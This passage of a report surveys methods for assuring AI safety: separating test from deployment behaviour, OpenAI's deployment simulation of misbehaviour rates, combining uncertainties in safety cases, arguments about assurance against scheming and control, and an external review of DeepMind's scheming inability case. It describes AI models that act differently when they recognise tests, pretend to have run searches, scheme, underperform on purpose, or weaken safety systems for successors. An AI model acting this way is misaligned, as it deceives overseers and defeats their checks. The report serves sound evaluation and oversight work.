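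| Inverted | the claim sets a limit, and the deployment rate breaks it although the test rate doesn't | a result about the test conditions only |
| Undetermined | nobody can estimate the difference | a weaker claim, with a statement of what evidence is missing |

Suppose one AI model always misbehaves in tests and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If an auditor averages the results from equal numbers of test-like and ordinary prompts, both models score 50%, and adding more prompts in the same proportions won't reveal the difference. To detect it, the auditor has to score the two kinds of prompts separately.

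In the TRACE audit procedure, the auditor first states the claim in measurable form. The auditor then builds a test-like version and an ordinary version of each task, and checks whether independent raters can tell them apart. After looking for signs that the AI model recognises the test, the auditor runs both versions on the same snapshot of the model and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones change its behaviour. In the final report, the auditor presents the original claim next to the restricted one.

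Vishwarupe and colleagues tried this on published cases. For BrowseComp, they would let Anthropic claim that Opus 4.6 achieved its score on the benchmark, but not that it would do equally well for users. In their most serious case, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, special training made AI models take fewer covert actions in tests. Covert actions increased again when the experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, so at least part of the improvement came from the models recognising the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues would restrict the claim to test conditions.

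Sorting claims this way adds no evidence. A claim is "inverted" when ED is less than P_T minus the limit, which is equivalent to P_D being above the limit. The classification therefore depends on the estimate of P_D, and in the worked example the −20 points are an assumption. To measure the difference instead, the auditor needs a convincing imitation of real use, but some tasks, such as an elaborate trap, have no natural counterpart.

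### Deployment simulation

Developers already have a large supply of realistic requests, because their customers have been sending them. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* uses old conversations to forecast how a new AI model, the candidate, will behave after release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick messages from users at random from recent conversations with the current AI model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
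2. The candidate writes a new reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another AI model, with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, grades the replies. The share it marks as failures is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new AI model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

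If the pharmacy chain replayed 100,000 old questions through the new version and graders found eight dangerous doses in the answers, it would forecast eight dangerous doses per 100,000 answers after release. The method replaces only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message responded to the old reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

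The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API requests, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of what the models do.

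#### How good the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the release.

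Across all the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
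|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. For *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was right to the decimal place. Like those of Jones and colleagues, they therefore can't serve as upper bounds.

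To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real serving set-up, which engineers can reduce. If the simulation had matched that set-up perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer who has measured such errors can include them when calculating overall risk.

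The paper compares how well two methods predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The baseline, an existing OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts that is built from real prompts that made earlier AI models misbehave, was correct in 7 of 13 (54%).

Those 13 cases include only misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer can't know before release which cases those will be. Across all 27 comparable cases the score was 20 against 16, a much smaller lead. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the others afterwards. Half of the baseline's six misses concern extremism, where Challenging Prompts recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict a change.

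Assuming that nothing would change was a stronger baseline. Deployment simulation predicted the actual rate more closely than GPT-5.2's old rate did for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. That makes it more useful for warning of large changes, which is what a safety case most needs from it, than for refining a rate that has hardly moved.

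The audit for unknown problems has had one success: the researchers showed afterwards that it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in real GPT-5.4 conversations. It could detect problems that occur in at least about one in 35,000 replies, assuming that it never misses a problem that occurs at least ten times in roughly 700,000 replies.

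#### Does the AI model notice the simulation?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read transcripts and decide which were tests. They also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
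|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copy usually recognised traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. When it misjudged real conversations, the users were mostly trying out the AI model or asking for help with schoolwork. These results are strong evidence that GPT-5.2 could not tell the simulation from real use. A developer would have to repeat the measurements for an AI model as suspicious as Mythos 5.2. The earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old AI model, and a newer model might notice that it didn't write them.

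#### Public chats

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. With 100,000 of these chats for each of three AI models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used the public chats to compare two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave less often in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though that difference could be due to chance.

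An auditor could therefore detect a tenfold error in a company's published rate, but probably not a twofold one. These tests covered only OpenAI models, on chats that people originally had with OpenAI models, so the method may work less well for other developers.

#### Agents with simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. A candidate model that could act on live systems might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

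A third AI model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour also roughly matched the real ones. They then used the method to predict that GPT-5.5, when used inside the company, would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

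#### What old conversations can't show

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. The worst harms in a safety case are usually rarer than that, so developers still need red teams and the other methods for rare failures.

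Old conversations also cover only past uses. People give a more capable AI model harder tasks, and new tools allow requests that nobody could have sent before. Attackers adapt too, and the old data doesn't include jailbreaks they invent later for the new model. Replaying the same conversations more times would not fill these gaps.

The graders judge single replies, so they would miss the double dose of paracetamol in the flu example. They also rely on the AI model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or disguise it, the graders could undercount failures even in a perfectly realistic simulation.

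### When two sound studies don't join

A safety case rarely relies on a single study. For example, a developer may measure how often an AI model writes something dangerous, while someone else measures how often a filter catches it. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) points out that two well-supported inferences don't automatically form a well-supported chain. He calls an extension from observed cases to unobserved ones *projectible* if the evidence warrants it, and his *projectibility audit* checks both the individual inferences and the connections between them.

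In one example, an AI model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when testers supply the relevant texts, and lawyers reviewing a research tool's drafts catch 99% of invented citations. Neither result shows that the reviewed memos are correct. If the tool overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations they can see, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both studies are accurate. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

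The audit describes the end of one study and the start of the next in five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The pharmacy's claim that fewer than one answer in 10,000 recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day can serve as a test. Suppose the supplier runs a deployment simulation and forecasts that its AI model will name such a dose in one of every 2,000 answers. The pharmacy tests its dose filter and finds that it blocks 95% of dangerous answers. Multiplying one in 2,000 by the 5% that get through gives one in 40,000, comfortably below the limit. (All these figures are invented.)

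| Field | Where the supplier's study ends | Where the filter study starts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | answers by the new AI model in the supplier's own chatbot | dangerous answers that pharmacists wrote as examples |
| Population | consumer chats that mention medicines | paracetamol questions from the pharmacy's website |
| Conditions | the chatbot's system prompt, with web search | the pharmacy's system prompt, without web search |
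| Outcome | advice that adds up to more than 4 grams a day | a stated figure above 4 grams a day |
| Period | forecast for March, from January's chats | questions from the previous summer |

None of the five fields matches, so the multiplication has no basis. The mismatch in the outcome field is particularly dangerous. "Two 500 mg tablets every three hours" adds up to 8 grams a day without stating any amount above 4 grams, so the supplier's grader would count it as a failure, but the pharmacy's filter might let it through.

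The pharmacy can make its tests resemble real use by running the new AI model on its customers' questions, with its own system prompt, and testing the filter on the dangerous answers that result. It can use each mismatch in the table to identify what to change.

Matching fields are still not enough, because the assumptions on both sides have to be compatible. The calculation the pharmacy needs is

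P(dangerous answer reaches a customer) = P(this AI model writes one) × P(the filter misses it, given that this AI model wrote it)

Suppose the filter's 95% is an average over several AI models' answers, most of which state the excessive dose as a plain number. If the new AI model usually makes the tablets-per-hour mistake, and the filter catches only 60% of those, the result is 1/2,000 × 40%, or one in 5,000. The claim fails, although both studies' measurements are correct and all five fields match. Comparing descriptions would not reveal the problem, because someone has to know or suspect that the filter's catch rate depends on the kind of mistake. Reynolds also requires the chain to carry forward each study's uncertainty and to allow for any data the studies share.

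Reynolds adds a procedure for finding assumptions when different organisations have produced the evidence, as usually happens when a company rents its AI model. He accepts that existing theories of test validity already allow for such assumptions, and one could object that all this merely tells people to check them. The audit doesn't produce a probability, and its quality depends on how precisely people fill in the fields. For example, entering "medical questions" on both sides of the table would have hidden the problem.

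Sometimes it is better to abandon the chain and test the finished system directly, which Reynolds calls *replacement*. He imagines a law firm that tests a research tool on 200 of its own requests of each type, checks the memos after lawyers have reviewed them, and accepts a defect rate of up to 3%. For questions about termination clauses, one defect in 200 gives an upper bound of 2.35% on the defect rate, which supports the claim that the tool meets the limit. For questions about notice periods, 18 defects in 200 refute the claim. The firm has no observations of the tool's next version, so the claim remains unresolved for that version.

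The pharmacy could likewise grade about 30,000 filtered answers to its own customers' questions. If none were dangerous, it would have its 95% upper bound of one in 10,000 without using the supplier's forecast or the filter study. This would not show that the supplier's forecast was right, and a pharmacy with a different filter could not rely on the result.

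## Combining the uncertainties into one statement of confidence

Suppose the pharmacy grades those 30,000 filtered answers, finds no dangerous ones and gets its 95% upper bound of one in 10,000. The questions date from the summer, but the assistant will answer customers in winter, and the supplier has since updated the AI model. The bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for these changes or for a wrong statistical model.

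### Sharing out the doubt

A 95% bound leaves 5% doubt, which the pharmacy can divide among the things that might go wrong. Here it assigns 2% to sampling, 2% to the change of version and 1% to the change of conditions.

1. **Sampling.** A bound that leaves 2% of doubt instead of 5% is −ln(0.02)/30,000, or 0.00013.
2. **Version.** If a typical update doubles or halves the failure rate, past changes have a spread (the standard deviation of their logarithms) of ln 2. Only 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.054 standard deviations above the centre, so the allowance is a factor of e^(2.054 × ln 2), or 4.15.
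3. **Test conditions.** OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations had a median error of 1.5 times. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, so the spread is ln(1.5)/0.674, or about 0.60. Leaving 1% of doubt gives a factor of about 4.05.

The combined bound is

0.00013 × 4.15 × 4.05 = 0.0022

or about one in 460. This is 22 times the plain bound, and the pharmacy's claim fails.

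The method works because the deployed model's failure probability can exceed 0.0022 only if at least one of the three allowances is too small. The chance of that is at most 2% + 2% + 1% = 5%, however the three errors are related. Dividing the 5% equally among the allowances would change the bound only slightly, to 0.0021.

If the pharmacy kept testing the old version, it would need about 660,000 clean answers to bring the combined bound down to one in 10,000. If it instead graded 30,000 answers from the new version and found no failures, it could drop the version factor and allocate that factor's 2% to sampling. The bound would then fall to about one in 2,300, and 130,000 clean answers from the new version would be enough to support the claim.

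Multiplying the three allowances requires no assumption about how the errors are related, but it is very cautious. If the errors were unrelated, all three allowances would fail together only four times in a million. The next table shows the results for the same inputs under other assumptions. Its first two rows also assume that, before testing, every failure probability was equally likely.

| Relation between the three errors | 95% bound |
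|---|---|
| unrelated | 0.00019 (1 in 5,200) |
| all large or all small together | 0.00084 (1 in 1,200) |
| unknown | 0.0022 (1 in 460) |

The claim fails in every row, so the conclusion that it fails is fairly secure. But a claim of one in 2,000 would pass in the first row and fail in the other two. The pharmacy would then have to argue that the errors are unrelated, which is hard to show. For example, an update that makes an AI model worse at unusual questions does more damage in a season when customers ask more of them.

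### Which of these numbers mean anything

The 30,000 clean answers and the typical update that doubles or halves the failure rate are invented for illustration, and the pharmacy chose how to split the 5%. Only the median error, a factor of 1.5, comes from measurements, which were of ChatGPT rather than a pharmacy's assistant. The method behind those measurements was designed to imitate real use closely, so a pharmacy that wrote its own test questions should expect larger errors.

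Even the measured input is weak for large errors, which matter most here. It is a median, which describes ordinary errors, and the factor of 4.05 comes from assuming that the large ones follow a bell curve. Williams and colleagues made 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, and one was too low by a factor of 21. On a bell curve with a spread of 0.60, an error that large lies about five standard deviations from the centre, and only about one set of 20 forecasts in 100,000 should contain one. The real distribution clearly has a heavier tail. Replacing 4.05 with 21 would raise the pharmacy's bound to 1.1%.

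The calculation also adds two different kinds of percentage. The 98% for sampling is a *confidence level*, which describes a procedure. If the failure probability were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 2% of the time. The 98% for the version is a *degree of belief* that this particular update did not raise the failure rate by more than a factor of 4.15. Someone might base that belief on past updates, but it is still about a single case.

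To add them properly, the pharmacy has to turn the confidence level into a belief, which requires a prior. If it considered every failure probability equally likely before the tests, it can be 98% sure that the old version's rate is below 0.00013, so the number doesn't change. A different prior would give a different bound. The final "95%" is therefore a judgement that uses test data, and the pharmacy should report it as one.

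### A 2% chance that the statistical model is wrong

So far the pharmacy has assumed that its statistical model has the right structure. Suppose it puts the chance that the structure is wrong at 2%, and thinks the failure rate would then be 10%. (Both figures are invented.) A system that visibly failed on a tenth of its answers could never get through 30,000 tests, so the flaw must be one the tests can't reveal. For instance, the graders might overlook a class of dangerous advice.

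Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend the same weighted average of the two risks that Ord and colleagues used for flawed arguments. If the three errors are unrelated and the pharmacy started with no view about the failure rate, the average risk with a sound model is about 0.00005. The expected risk is then

R = 0.98 × 0.00005 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00205

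The possible flaw contributes 0.002 of the total, or nearly 98%. Ten times as many clean tests of the same kind would lower the total only to 0.002005. The pharmacy would gain far more by having a second group of pharmacists grade a sample independently, since that could expose the flaw.

Adding this 0.002 to the combined bound of 0.0022 would be wrong, because 0.002 is an average and 0.0022 is a limit. To include the flaw in the bound, the pharmacy has to take its probability out of the same 5% allowance for error. Allocating 2% to the statistical model leaves 1% for each of the other three doubts and raises the bound to 0.0031. If the chance of a flaw were above 5%, no number of clean tests could bring the 95% bound below 10%, the failure rate the flaw would cause.

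### From one number to a whole argument

A safety case contains many claims that no number of tests can settle, such as that staff would switch a system off in an emergency. *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases in general, offers a way to express confidence in a case that includes such claims. Assessors first check that each group of lower claims implies the claim above it. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and resolve each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They assign probabilities only after completing these steps.

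These probabilities are separate from any number inside the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of a claim, with 95% confidence, that a system's reliability is better than "three nines", or 99.9%. An assessor might be only 80% sure that the case establishes this claim. In the pharmacy's case, the bound of 0.0022 is part of the claim, and doubt about whether the graders' decisions were recorded correctly lowers the assessor's confidence that the case establishes it.

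Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two ways to carry confidence up through an argument. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the confidences in the parts, and each doubt d is 1 − c, then

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

product: confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Adding the doubts uses the same reasoning as the pharmacy's division of its 5%, so the result holds however the parts are related. If the doubts add up to more than 1, this method gives a confidence of zero. Multiplying the confidences in the parts gives a higher figure, but assumes that the parts are independent.

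Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that a company would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline. Three subclaims support it:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The company revises its safety case within five days of detection.
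- It takes the system offline within one day of finding that the top claim is no longer true.

Each subclaim has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. The seventh part is the claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. The study uses invented confidences between 60% and 90% for these parts. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the first method gives zero confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives 17%.

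Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven parts are equally certain, each needs a confidence of 99.29% when the doubts are added, or 99.27% when the confidences are multiplied. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve for any of the parts, and the fragment is only a small piece of a full safety case. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 parts would need 99.95% for each.

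### Asking a panel of language models

Somebody has to estimate the confidence in each part. One established way to collect expert judgements is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts and no time to recruit them, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

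The script gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and set the randomness high to encourage variety. Each copy estimated a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, the copies saw a summary and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers stayed steady.

The researchers checked the panel by asking it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the AI model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters. The panel also avoided extreme probabilities. It tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though that pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

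They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was to hold up:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data could undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores may hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
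| Developers may not see how others enhance the AI model | 62% |
| The AI model schemes and gets past fine-tuning | 19% |

If these eight defeaters were independent, the chance that all of them are unfounded would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of them, so this figure isn't a forecast for a finished case.

Repeating the whole procedure ten times changed the estimates by only four to seven points, which the study presents as a strength of the method. But fifty copies of one AI model share the same training and can make the same mistake, even when they are given different job titles. Consistent answers show that the procedure is repeatable, which a regulator would value, but they are little evidence that 67% is the right number. Seven quite different doubts also all received between 62% and 73%, which is suspicious. For now, Barrett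 and colleagues would use human experts, perhaps with AI assistance.

Barrett and colleagues also have wider doubts about the numbers. Both methods treat every part as equally important. Both also penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, so a careful case with many small steps can score worse than a careless one with few. Assessors may adjust the results by hand, but that makes them harder to reproduce. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a finished cyber case could easily score close to zero, and that the figures are useful mainly for comparing arguments.

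One such comparison helps decide which defeater to investigate first. In the study's example, disproving the worry that attacks go undetected for weeks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while disproving the worry that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. The first worry is also easier to investigate, so the team should start there. That conclusion could hold even if the individual probabilities had large errors.

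Practising safety engineers are mostly sceptical of numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary, 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. A simpler alternative is to count how many defeaters (doubts about the argument) a team has resolved, writing 8|10 for eight out of ten. This avoids false precision, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

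### The same confidences, seven answers

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either of their original methods for general use, because both give very low results and largely ignore how an argument is built. Their new approach asks how the subclaims relate to one another. They compare the possible formulas using three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence |
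|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | sum of doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | product of conditional confidences | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | average | 85% |
| Each covers a separate share, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | weighted average | 86.5% |
| All address the same doubts | highest single confidence | 90% |
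| Each independently supports the whole claim | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

(The third row uses conditional confidences of 89% and 95% for the later subclaims, and the averages treat the three figures as confidence within each share of the risk.)

The structure of the argument can matter much more than a few percentage points of confidence in any one part. Testing for the same fault in two different ways reduces doubt, but relying on two steps that both have to work increases it. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and a separate analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

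The 99.5% figure depends on the two methods failing independently. If assessors are only 90% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although extra evidence can hardly have made the program worse. A more sensible minimum would be the confidence in the better method alone, which doesn't require the two to be independent.

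Confidence in the cyber case remains low under the new approach. The case's three subclaims describe steps that each rely on the previous one, so multiplying the conditional confidences is exactly right. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8% when they leave out the seventh part. This figure is low because the study assumed low confidences.

Averages have the opposite weakness. If 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims have 99% confidence and the last has 1%, the average is still 94%. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 earlier methods and found that all could give implausible results, often for reasons like this. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their logical check would reject the weak subclaim before anyone calculated an average. That is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but a reader who sees only the 94% can't tell whether anyone did the check.

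For subclaims that depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which facts influence which, with a probability for each link. In their example, which uses made-up inputs, faulty software would pass its tests 33% of the time, partly because the program that judges the test results is unreliable. Requiring a specification that is easy to test reduces this to 13%. They value the exercise for revealing the weak point.

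### Whether high assurance about scheming is attainable

Showing that the risk is acceptably low is much harder when the harm is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. One pessimistic argument in the AI safety field concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely. It uses a limit of 0.25% on the total risk of such a catastrophe that an AI company imposes over its lifetime. According to this argument, if companies build such systems within four years, they have less than a 20% chance of showing that they meet the limit.

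One obstacle is security. A company would have to protect its AI model's weights against the highest-priority hacking operations of the most capable states. The other is scheming, and here the argument goes step by step:

1. Suppose all the evidence turns out well: the AI model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all point away from scheming. The chance of scheming might then fall to about 3%. An outcome this favourable has a probability of only about 15%.
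2. Going from 3% to 0.25% requires a further reduction of 12 or 13 times.
3. The reduction could come from *control*, meaning safeguards that work even if the AI model is trying to defeat them. There is perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction is infeasible at a cost the company could bear, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold one is.
4. A tenfold reduction would leave 0.3%, still slightly above the limit.

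Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research. Optimistically, they would add about six years' worth of work, but five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster. Those systems might be scheming too, so the company would need a safety case for them before it could trust their help.

All these probabilities are personal judgements, like the confidences in the cyber study, and someone with a different starting view of scheming would get different results. The limit matters as much as the evidence, because with a limit of 5%, the favourable result in the first step would already be enough as far as scheming is concerned, though the security problem would remain. The exact figures don't affect the general point that being 80% sure an AI model is safe is much easier than finding evidence that would justify being 99.75% sure, even if the model is in fact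 safe.

More optimistic researchers mostly defend a lower level of assurance. One proposal is to begin with an AI system that people can check, trust it to judge whether a slightly more capable successor is safe, and repeat this until the last system far exceeds human ability. Its supporters think this could justify more than 90% confidence. Even that would be demanding, because by the product rule ten handovers at 99% confidence each give about 90% overall. These researchers also distinguish extinction-level threats from misuse of existing AI models, where thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards can already provide strong evidence.

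The two sides therefore disagree less about what companies can prove than about whether they should write safety cases anyway. Critics worry that writing one encourages researchers to defend a conclusion instead of investigating it. They also doubt that a company in a race would pause because its case was too weak, and some think a more careful company shouldn't, since pausing would leave development to less careful rivals. Critics would prefer that companies publish reports on the risks they have found, and they favour tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

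Supporters reply that writing a safety case exposes problems that ordinary testing misses. For example, an AI model might turn against its users too rarely for tests to catch, but often enough to do so at least once in millions of conversations. If that copy of the model could then persuade other copies to do the same, a single failure would spread. Thinking through a safety case led one researcher to propose using several AI models with different weaknesses, so that the same argument would not persuade them all.

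Barrett and colleagues also recommend the exercise despite their doubts about its numbers, because it makes developers look systematically for gaps. They think developers and regulators can realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks. They suggest showing the executives who decide on a release the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of expert agreement next to any confidence figure. They advise saying that a harm has a 10% chance of happening rather than a 90% chance of not happening, because people tend to accept more risk when they hear the second version.

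A safety case can do all of this without reaching 99.75% confidence. The critics' worry about biased reasoning is a good reason to allow a safety case whose conclusion is that the risk is too high. A company that finds a 3% chance of scheming should report that figure and the doubts behind it, even if its limit is 0.25%.

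## Reviewing a safety case from outside

A developer that writes a safety case usually wants to deploy the system, and people are slow to find faults in an argument whose conclusion suits them. Outside reviewers have less reason to want that conclusion, but they know less about the system. Two kinds of outside review have produced detailed public results. Six people studied Google DeepMind's scheming safety case from published documents, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material.

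### Six reviewers and a published case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett and colleagues, describes a review by six people who each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. The reviewers' only contact with DeepMind was before they began, when the company clarified the top claim, and near the end, when it could comment on a draft. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the safety case writers' bias toward finding it safe.

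Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that nobody's first impressions shaped the others'. The group then worked through six steps:

1. They fixed the scope, by asking which decision the case supports, which harm it rules out and how long it holds.
2. They looked for a description of the system and of the people and oversight around it, and wrote their own where DeepMind had published none.
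3. They traced possible routes to severe harm themselves, so that DeepMind's list wouldn't limit what they thought of.
4. They searched for defeaters. Two reviewers each checked every claim in one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work.
5. They weighed the evidence, by asking how strongly the test results supported the claims that depended on them.
6. They wrote *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment.

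The reviewers found serious gaps in the case during the first two steps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers answered that society hasn't agreed on this, so the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. For their own work, they took severe harm to mean a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" in the claim included its memory, tools and safeguards. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back at this point and asked for the missing information, but instead they spent much of their time reconstructing it.

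Tracing the routes to harm revealed an easily missed one, in which an AI model could weaken the company's safety systems without doing serious damage itself, and a more capable successor could later exploit the weakness. This could happen even without misalignment, if staff relied on the model too much. A safety case limited to whether today's model can cause severe harm would not cover this route.

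The reviewers used these routes to decide how strict to be, borrowing a scheme from the car industry that combines the severity of the harm, people's exposure to the danger and the chance of bringing it under control. They applied a high standard because the harm was severe by definition, exposure could be very broad if all of Google used the system, and control was uncertain.

#### Two accidents as counter-examples

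DeepMind's argument assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind said it supported this with "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also found incidents that contradict the assumption.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change reached a system with wide access and got past the usual controls without any skilled deception.

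Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike incident is a full counter-example. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case concerns deliberate sabotage. But to cause this kind of damage deliberately, an AI model would only have to hide a single change until it took effect, which takes much less stealth than a long campaign.

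#### How much the test results prove

To weigh a test result E as evidence for a claim C, the reviewers asked whether E is more likely if C is true than if it is false. The comparison can be written as a likelihood ratio:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose an AI model without the stealth of the best humans has a 90% chance of solving at most two of the five stealth challenges, and a model with that stealth has a 10% chance of scoring that low. Such a score is then nine times as likely from a model without the ability, so a reader who started at 50% should become 90% confident that the ability is missing. But a model with the ability might underperform on purpose, or the challenges might not test the stealth that matters in real work. If these possibilities raise its chance of scoring that low to 60%, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.5 and the reader's confidence falls to 60%.

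These figures are invented. The reviewers published verbal ratings rather than numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the test results overlapped. They rated the stealth tests as moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that matters in deployment. They rated the situational awareness tests the same way. The two reviewers found the exercise valuable but did not find its results directly useful.

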